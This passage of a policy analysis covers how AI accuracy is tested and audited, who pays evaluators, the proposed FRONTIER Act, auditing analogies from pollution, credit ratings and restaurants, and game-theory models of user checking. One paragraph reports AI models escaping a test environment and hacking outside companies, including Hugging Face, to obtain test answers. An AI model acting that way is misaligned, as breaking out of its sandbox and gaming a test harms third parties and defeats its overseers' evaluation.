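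NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more encouraging test, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Half the questions assumed the falsehood was true, including one that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story.

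The AI summaries above search results corrected fewer of the falsehoods than the chatbots did, and left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries corrected most of the falsehoods, while Microsoft Bing's left most uncorrected. So a good score for chatbots may not apply to AI summaries, even when the same company provides both.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. This is a reasonable objection, because a 25% failure rate on questions built around propaganda is weak evidence of how often Google is wrong about recipes or train times. But the same objection applies to benchmarks on which developers report high scores, since few users ask graduate-level science questions.

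Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and the searches that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. Correcting known errors helps anyone who asks the same question, but it also means that repeating the 30 questions would probably show an improvement, whether or not the products had become more accurate on the millions of untested questions.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

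These findings might already be out of date, because AI systems improve quickly. The BBC's own results partly support this. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the later one used free versions, so the improvement may have been larger with the same versions. But the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

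NewsGuard's regular tests showed the opposite trend for a time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The rate rose partly because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. The EBU and BBC quote NewsGuard's finding that non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share with false claims therefore rose much less, from about 26% to 35%. The overall rate had fallen to just over 28% by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), but some movement is to be expected because each round uses only a handful of false claims.

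In METR's study, the share of repairs that maintainers would merge grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. That would mean the gap is widening, but METR considers the evidence weak, and the difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

The strongest evidence for rapid progress on realistic work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

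This is a very large gain on a standard much closer to a customer's than automatic tests are. It is hard to argue that higher benchmark scores reflect only practice at benchmarks when an agent can deliver two in five freelance projects to a professional standard.

The index is less informative about accuracy because each project gets a single verdict, which covers appearance, completeness and usefulness as well as correctness. A reviewer may reject a correct report because it looks poor, or accept a well-presented one with a wrong figure. The agent also receives a full brief with the files it needs, so the index doesn't test whether the agent can help somebody who leaves out an important symptom. The 41.3% is for the model working at high effort. Anthropic's comparison gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so what customers get depends a great deal on which model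 and settings they pay for.

A higher success rate also does not remove the need to check. When agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects, a sensible client would not have used their work at all. At a 41.3% success rate, the work is often good enough to use, but a client who accepted every project without checking would still receive about 59 substandard ones in every 100.

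## Independent evaluators and auditors: access, payment and consequences

The tests that came closest to measuring accuracy in use took a lot of work. Broadcasters had journalists mark thousands of answers by hand, and Bean and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 people to try out chatbots. Outside checks can replace users' own only if somebody repeats such work for each important product and each major update, and publishes bad results as readily as good ones. That depends on what evaluators can see, who pays them, and what a developer loses when evaluators find a fault.

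### Four kinds of examiner

Benchmark operators run fixed tests and publish the scores. The companies Artificial Analysis and LMArena do this, and the nonprofit research group Epoch AI does similar work. They mostly have the same access as paying customers, because they send questions to a model and mark its answers. The companies earn money by selling testing and analysis to businesses, including developers whose models they rank.

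A developer that pays for a test may also get to see it. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not confirm that it kept the agreement.

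Research evaluators run studies to answer particular questions. Some, such as the broadcasters, test public products through ordinary accounts. Others, such as METR and Apollo Research, specialise in testing models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Donors, research grants and the evaluators' own budgets pay for much of this work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

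Government institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund them, and developers let them test some models before release. Both concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, although in 2025 the American centre also compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on general knowledge, science and mathematics.

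An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, usually with access the public lacks. The developer normally hires and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts.

| Examiner | What it can usually see | Who usually pays | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark operator | Answers from models on sale | Business customers, investors, grants | Ability and accuracy on fixed tasks |
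| Research evaluator | Answers from products on sale; sometimes unreleased models | Donors, grants, its own budget | Everyday accuracy or dangerous abilities, depending on the evaluator |
| Government institute | Models on sale and some unreleased ones | Taxpayers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Auditor | Internal records, staff and systems | The developer | Safety and security practices |

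Commercial testing of AI is broader than this. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, describes firms that employ doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge whether a system would work reliably in their field. Of all assurance providers, these firms come closest to testing everyday accuracy, but a private report for one client doesn't help anyone else choose a product.

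### How much of the work concerns ordinary accuracy

Examiners with privileged access spend little time on whether a chatbot gets its facts right. The main American proposal for compulsory examinations, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would limit examiners to catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evaded control. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, and any number of them died, it would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

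Brundage and colleagues define their subject more broadly, with audits that would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behavior includes errors that harm users because a system is unreliable, and the paper mentions false medical information and buggy code among the failures that developers need to prevent. These audits could therefore examine accuracy, but auditors would have to divide their attention between accuracy and the other risks.

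Most independent work on everyday accuracy comes from people with no special access, such as the broadcasters, the medical researchers and Artificial Analysis with its factual questions. They can count wrong answers, but they can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data, how many versions a developer tried before publishing a score, which internal results it left out, or what its users ask. An auditor with training records, a full set of internal test results and a sample of user questions could find out all of this. Auditors could use this method to check accuracy as well as catastrophic risk, but somebody would have to commission the work.

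*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) shows how much outsiders now depend on what developers volunteer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and that nobody had noticed at the time. No independent body had the power to discover these incidents or make the companies report them. Likewise, if an internal test showed that a new model invents more citations than the old one, no independent body could find out or make the company report it.

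Even testers who need no special access face obstacles. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop at which Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, listed a lack of protection against retaliation, few common standards and little accountability for the audited party. Speakers at the workshop wanted legal protection for good-faith testing, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. This protection would matter for accuracy testing too because, for example, testers who pose as ordinary customers may break a developer's terms of service.

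### Why good tests are underfunded

A tester collects only part of the value of its published results, because others can use them without paying. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) formalizes this. An AI model's score is its true quality, plus a systematic bias from causes such as contamination, plus random noise divided by B, the benchmark's validity. If B halves, the noise doubles and buyers learn less from the score.

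A benchmark's validity comes from its questions. In the model, a question helps to separate the best AI systems when its difficulty is close to their ability, since they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. A question also becomes less useful as developers or AI systems are exposed to it. Its usefulness is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, z is its degree of exposure (from 0 to 1), and φ is largest when θ equals c. A half-exposed question is therefore half as useful as an unexposed one of the same difficulty.

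As models improve, c rises and the old questions become too easy. The benchmark operator then needs harder questions, which fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so the operator has to spend more over time just to keep its test as informative as before.

The operator decides how much to spend by comparing the cost with its own share of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark's value to everybody is four times the square root of what the operator spends on it, with both amounts in millions of dollars. The best amount for society is $4 million, which produces a benchmark worth $8 million. An operator that collects only a quarter of the value does best to spend $250,000, a sixteenth of the ideal amount, and its benchmark is worth $2 million. An operator that collects half the value does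 best to spend $1 million, a quarter of the ideal amount. These fractions depend on the square root, but Esposito and Zhang show that the operator invests too little whenever it captures less than the full value.

The argument about cost is weaker for tests of everyday accuracy than for tests of the limits of AI ability. Esposito and Zhang support it with data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers and gains if people think experts are scarce. But a buyer may not need the hardest questions. If one chatbot gets 1% of routine tax questions wrong and another gets 3% wrong, the difference matters a great deal to people who never check, although both would look nearly perfect on a leaderboard. A tester needs about 1,000 ordinary questions to detect that difference, because chance could easily hide it in a sample of 100.

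Language models can write many of those questions from reliable sources, as GPT-5 did for AA-Omniscience, but a person may still have to mark open-ended answers. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs three minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. Testing ten products every month in one subject would cost $600,000 a year, which is a small sum for the AI industry but a large one for a university department.

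### What it costs to run a test

Running the questions through a model costs money too. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the best models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and do more internal reasoning before they answer. They give several current examples:

- One run of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000.
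- Testing GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 at its most efficient reasoning setting.
- A single run of GAIA, which tests AI assistants, cost more than $2,829.

A test that costs $40,000 today would cost $360,000 in two years if its cost tripled each year, and about $13 million if its cost grew eighteenfold each year. Evaluators may also need to run a test more than once. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a finding that an AI agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. A single run doesn't measure that kind of reliability, and eight runs cost eight times as much.

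GardenBench shows how much cheaper a simple test can be. It has about 100 short everyday tasks, such as recognising something in a photograph or extracting a fact from a text, and a program marks the answers by exact match. The full set costs less than $50 to run, so daily testing costs at most about $18,000 a year, whereas running the $40,000 leaderboard daily would cost $14.6 million. Canadian public research grants fund GardenBench, and its results are on a public website.

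Daily testing can catch changes that a test on launch day misses. Over two weeks in August 2026, the top three models often swapped ranks. Some of this movement must be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. But in a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model. Tasks with one exact answer are the easiest to test this way, because a cheap automatic marker can't judge whether a summary of a lease left out an important clause.

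Money is therefore a smaller obstacle to measuring simple factual accuracy than to measuring performance on long professional tasks. Charities or governments could pay for tests of factual accuracy at little cost. The developer is the obvious source of money for tests of long professional tasks, but its funding creates a conflict of interest.

### What happened when polluters paid their auditors

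Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose business.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the other plants, the researchers made several changes together:

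- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny pieces of soot and dust, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

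Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from incentives rather than from honest or skilled auditors replacing bad ones. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got nearly all of them. Central payment without repeat measurements might have had much less effect, because an auditor on a fixed fee could save effort by inventing readings.

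Accuracy testing could copy this design quite closely. A second team can put the same questions to the same version of a chatbot, or re-mark a sample of stored answers, and compare the results. Safety audits are harder to repeat because a judgement that a developer's precautions are adequate is not based on a measurement. There are also far fewer AI companies to audit than factories in Gujarat, so a randomly assigned auditor could still hope for later consulting work or a job from one of them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors.

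### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970. The agencies then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, a problem that benchmark operators also face.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared two agencies that began charging issuers at different times. Moody's charged issuers from 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for these bonds until 1974. In those years, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it too began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings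 was greatest.

The worst failure involved bonds backed by American home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly in 2006. The ratings failed partly because the agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country, and partly because issuers paid for the ratings. An issuer could ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous, so an agency with stricter models would have lost business.

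Investors read these ratings and acted on them, and many regulations required them to. AI evaluators mostly lack such an audience, but having one doesn't keep raters honest and can even make a lenient rating worth more to the company buying it.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County avoided this conflict because government inspectors carried them out. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to post their grade (A, B or C) at the entrance. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades, with revenue rising by about 6% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

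The study became a standard example of how disclosure improves quality, but a re-analysis did not support its health finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Other counties in the region, which had not changed their grading, showed the same drop.

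The re-analysis concerned illness, so the finding that customers responded to the grades still stands. Diners see one large letter when choosing a restaurant, whereas shoppers almost never opened the software licences that sellers posted online. This difference suggests that where a result appears matters a great deal. The equivalent for AI would be a measured error rate on the page where people open a chatbot or pay for it. It is uncertain whether the food became safer. Restaurants may have cleaned only what inspectors look at, or inspectors may have become more generous once a point or two could decide whether a restaurant kept its A. Benchmark scores can likewise rise because developers improve only what is tested or because evaluators grade more generously.

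### Audits and licensed verifiers for AI

The most detailed proposal comes from a group of more than 40 contributors led by Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. They want auditors to see internal records, training processes and models, to interview staff, and to examine the company as a whole as well as its individual models. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the group recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and take less on trust. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

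They also want a finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after an update. This would suit accuracy well, because a new version can quickly make a test result obsolete. They are less definite about payment. They call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for a body to audit the auditors. They say researchers should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but they don't settle on one.

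AVERI also has to raise money. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), its funders include Fathom, several charitable donors and the AI Underwriting Company, whose staff also contributed to the paper. AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of AI developers, but not from executives.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a related idea she calls regulatory markets. A government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer has to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better methods, and the government can revoke their licences. Hadfield and Freedman, who runs Fathom, argue that this would build expertise outside the developers, where little exists today.

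The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this into law, with two layers. Large developers (at least $1 billion in spending on AI and more than $50 million in revenue over three years) would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety plans. Very large ones (at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue) would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees the second layer as a way to use specialists' knowledge without writing detailed technical standards into law.

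| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Licensed verifiers in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | Random assignment | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
| Who repeats the work | Hardly anybody | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Another verifier, if an official orders it |
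| What the examiner risks by being lenient | Very little | Lower pay | Its licence |

The bill has some real safeguards. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a good reason to put faults in writing. The compliance auditors' fees could not depend on their findings, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

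A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict, because a developer can hire somebody else next time. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of four developers, and any developer it criticises will leave. A harsh report costs it $2 million a year, while a lenient one that is discovered costs it its licence, worth $8 million a year. Leniency therefore pays if the chance of discovery is below 25%, or below 50% if the verifier has only two clients. If an official assigned verifiers to developers, criticism would cost the verifiers nothing, and even a small chance of discovery would deter leniency.

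A lenient verdict on an AI product's accuracy would be easier to expose than one on catastrophic risk, where poor precautions may go unnoticed until a disaster happens. Any newspaper or university could put a few hundred questions to the product and publish the answers.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the whole approach, including several state versions, mainly because developers choose and pay their verifiers. California's bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private organisation's standards, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without protecting them completely. Virginia is studying the idea. Such legal protection gives developers even more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

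### Insurance instead of certificates

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct to a high standard.

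An insurer has too little reason to insist on precautions against catastrophes that would cause more damage than its capital could cover, because it can't lose more than that capital. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year, but an insurer with $1 billion of capital expects to lose only $10 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends preparing a federal fund for losses too large for private insurers. That would help victims, but it would leave insurers with less to lose.

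According to CSIS, a think tank in Washington, insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, which they need to set prices. It recommends a national database of incidents and licensed verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield likewise think that insurance for AI catastrophes can't develop until insurers have an independent assessment to rely on. The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they appear to, since insurers would probably want verifiers' reports. The difference is that the verifiers' customers would be insurers, who would lose money if a report were lenient.

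In principle, ordinary errors are easier to insure than catastrophes because they are frequent, separate and mostly small, like car accidents, and insurers are good at pricing such losses. But insurance, like liability, works only if somebody discovers the error and makes a claim.

### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, that it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and that nothing more had happened by September. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

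Industry opinion is divided. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Industry critics thought the audits in an earlier draft were too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that House Democrats were preparing a special committee on AI, with the power to demand documents, if they won the chamber. They won it in November, so AI legislation will probably get more attention in 2027, but it may not take this form.

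Professional rules could help in the meantime. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, proposes testing assessors' competence regularly, keeping public registers, and publishing the outcome when an assessor breaks the rules. Assessors would also carry insurance against their own mistakes once insurers could provide it. Under these rules, an assessor could lose its standing for poor work, but developers would still choose which assessors to hire.

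### What gives findings force

Even an honest and competent finding changes nothing if the developer can ignore it. Duflo and her colleagues documented a similar problem with pollution inspections in a second Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator inspected a random group of plants more than twice as often as before, but their average pollution hardly fell. The regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding, so most of the extra inspections found violations too small for it to punish.

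Large buyers can write penalties into their contracts. According to Fortune, Brundage thinks businesses may demand audits before they buy, and he and his colleagues want governments to do the same, especially in health and defence. To check accuracy, a hospital could require an independent test on the kinds of questions it asks and a refund if the error rate exceeded a stated limit, and only its purchasing department would have to read the result.

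The effect of publication, by contrast, depends on what the public gets to see. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a summary of each examination and a copy with sensitive parts removed, and would have to justify the removals. For benchmarks, Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing the questions, which ruins the test, and publishing how the operator writes, marks and replaces them, which lets outsiders judge whether the test is any good. An accuracy audit could follow the same rule by keeping its questions secret and publishing the error rate, the method and the date.

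Governments can also punish developers for false claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' records, which it advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that such figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed to explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its claims in line with the auditor's findings.

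A rate that low is hard to prove. Even if experts found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours. A hospital can't do this before signing a contract, so it has to trust the figure. A regulator that asks for the evidence protects every hospital at once.

The second case involved Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, said in April 2025 that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general writing, barely better than chance. The tool's developers had trained it mainly on academic text. The final order, in August 2025, banned Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers, but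 again imposed no fine.

Independent tests make such cases easier to bring, because a regulator can compare the published results with the advertisement. But this kind of enforcement requires a specific claim. A developer that says only that its chatbot is helpful and can make mistakes hasn't stated an error rate, so a regulator can't easily show that it lied about one. If regulators punish developers for publishing false figures but never for publishing none, cautious developers may stop publishing them.

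The FRONTIER Act would not change this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill would stop states from adding their own audit rules on catastrophic risk but would preserve laws that apply to every business. Texas could therefore still bring a case like the one against Pieces. The bill would also require developers to publish a report with each new model, including its languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks, and would forbid them to mislead readers about the required contents. The report would not have to include how often the model's answers are wrong.

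## Whether outside checks displace checking by users

If evaluators catch careless developers, users have less reason to check answers themselves. Economists call this crowding out. It does no harm if the evaluator deters at least as much shirking as the user checking it replaces. Adding an evaluator to the inspection game shows when that is likely.

### An outside checker in the inspection game

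In the original game, the developer saved 2 by shirking but lost 20 if caught. The user lost 1 by checking an answer and 50 by relying on a bad one. The user checked 10% of answers, and the developer shirked on 2%. Suppose an evaluator now detects shirking with probability e, whether or not the user checks, and the developer loses the same 20 if the evaluator detects it. The evaluator reports too late to prevent the user's loss.

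If users check a share p of answers, a shirking developer loses the 20 with probability p + e − pe. Shirking breaks even when this probability equals s, the effort saved divided by the loss if caught. Here s is 2/20, or 10%. Users therefore settle at a checking rate of (s − e)/(1 − e).

| Evaluator's chance of detecting shirking | Answers users check | Answers the developer shirks on | Bad answers users rely on | User's average loss per answer, including checks |
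|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 1.80% | 1 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2% | 1.89% | 1 |
| 9% | 1.1% | 2% | 1.98% | 1 |
| Over 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weak evaluator only leads users to check less. Shirking stays at 2% because it depends on the user's stakes, which the evaluator doesn't change. Users lose exactly as much to the extra bad answers they miss as they save on checks. The developer is no better or worse off, so the evaluator's whole budget is wasted. Once the evaluator's checking rate, e, passes 10%, the developer no longer gains by shirking even if nobody else checks, and the evaluator replaces the users.

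An evaluator can reach that point more easily if its findings hurt the developer more than one user's complaint does. If a published finding cost the developer 200 instead of 20, a detection rate just over 1% would be enough. This is a good reason to prefer professional testers, provided buyers read the findings and act on them.

The table also assumes that users know how good the evaluator is. If they think it detects 12% of shirking when it detects only 5%, they will stop checking, and the developer will gain by shirking on every answer until users find out. Overrating an evaluator can therefore do far more harm than having no evaluator.

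Shirking would rise slightly, to 2.1%, if the evaluator's 5% of detections came early enough to prevent the user's loss, because users would have less to fear from a bad answer. Even a strong evaluator removes only the need to check for shirking. Careful developers also make mistakes, so a patient deciding on a drug dose may still have good reason to check.

### When the evaluator covers only some uses

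Suppose half of users' questions are about medical facts, where the evaluator detects 20% of shirking, and half are about leases, which it doesn't test. If users know this, they stop checking medical answers and keep checking 10% of answers about leases. Shirking falls to zero on medical questions and stays at 2% on lease questions. Users check half as much as before and are better off.

If users don't know which questions the evaluator tests, they have to check medical and lease answers at the same rate. The developer still never shirks on medical answers, so checking is worthwhile only if shirking on leases reaches 4%. Users then check 10% of all answers, and overall shirking is still 2%, but all of it is now on leases. If the evaluator tested 90% of questions, shirking on the remaining 10% would reach 20%.

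This applies only to effort that a developer can direct at particular uses, such as hiring doctors to review medical answers. Cleaner training data may improve both medical answers and answers about leases, so a developer that spent less on it would risk detection in the medical tests. A tester can limit the rest of the problem by stating clearly what it did not test, or by choosing topics at random and keeping the choice secret. If it tested a random half of the topics each time, the developer would face an average detection rate of 10% on every topic, which is just at the threshold.

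### Models in which trust evolves

Few people work out the best rate of checking. Evolutionary game theory assumes that they instead copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread. Several recent papers apply it to AI users, developers and those who monitor them. The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all the papers described below, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The papers model safety rather than accuracy, but developers face much the same choice about both, because they can save money by doing less work on either.

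*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user and a developer who meet ten times. It treats trust as a reduction in checking, following *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025). Developers are either always safe or always unsafe. There are five types of user. The first always uses the AI without checking, the second never uses it, and the third checks every time and stops using it once they find it unsafe. The other two start by checking every time and later check only a quarter of the time. One makes this change after three safe results in a row, and the other after three unsafe results, when they have already stopped using the AI.

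In most of the simulations, a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 from each use, pays 0.5 for safety and pays a penalty v for an unsafe product in use. A check costs the user m. The average payoffs per round for the three simplest types of user are:

| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI, never checks | user 4, developer 3.5 | user −0.8, developer 4 − v |
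| Checks every time | user 4 − m, developer 3.5 | user −0.08 − m, developer (4 − v)/10 |
| Never uses AI | user 0, developer −0.5 | user 0, developer 0 |

Three simple outcomes can be stable: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, and safe AI that everybody uses. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the last arises when penalties exceed the cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check occasionally.

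But in their equations, a penalty above 0.5 keeps a safe market safe even if no user ever checks, because they assume that an unsafe developer incurs the penalty whether or not its customers notice anything. The penalty therefore already represents a successful outside check, like an evaluator with e above 10% in the inspection game. Users' checks still affect whether the market reaches that state, because a market where nobody uses AI is also stable when unsafe products do more harm than good.

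User checking matters more when the penalty is weak. At v = 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves. If everybody uses AI at first, developers earn more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check. The required share falls to about 6% at v = 0.3 and to zero at v = 0.5, so penalties and user checking are substitutes in this model. The 11% figure assumes ten rounds, where a developer that loses a customer after the first round gives up nine more payments. With only two rounds, more than 20% of users would have to check.

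The simulations with v = 0.1 show how hard it is to keep enough users checking. When checks cost little, developers became and stayed safe. When a check cost 0.5, users stopped checking once developers were safe, developers took advantage, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1, a quarter of the value of a safe product, checking collapsed and users eventually gave up on AI.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error. When checking reduced a user's payoff by 2, safe development died out if these agents tried a random strategy 1% of the time, but 56% of developers stayed safe if they did so 10% of the time. The random choices kept some users checking even when it wasn't worthwhile. People who check real AI products out of curiosity or habit might have the same effect.

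A real developer could also behave well until users trusted it and then cut its effort, a strategy that Perret and colleagues include in their model but Bashir and colleagues do not. Against a user who checks three times and then a quarter of the time, the developer would play an average of about 3.5 unsafe rounds in the remaining seven and, on the payoffs above, earn about 24 over all ten rounds, compared with 35 for staying safe. The strategy would earn more than staying safe only if trusting users checked less than about 4% of the time, so even rare checks could prevent it if users always recognised a fault and left.

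### Making trust depend on the evaluator's record

Users can also check the evaluator instead of the product. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, which could be private auditors working for a government. A regulator receives a payoff of 4 when a user adopts AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement reduces its payoff by 0.5. Because the regulator never gains by enforcing the rules, it doesn't impose the official penalty, and developers skip safety work however severe that penalty is.

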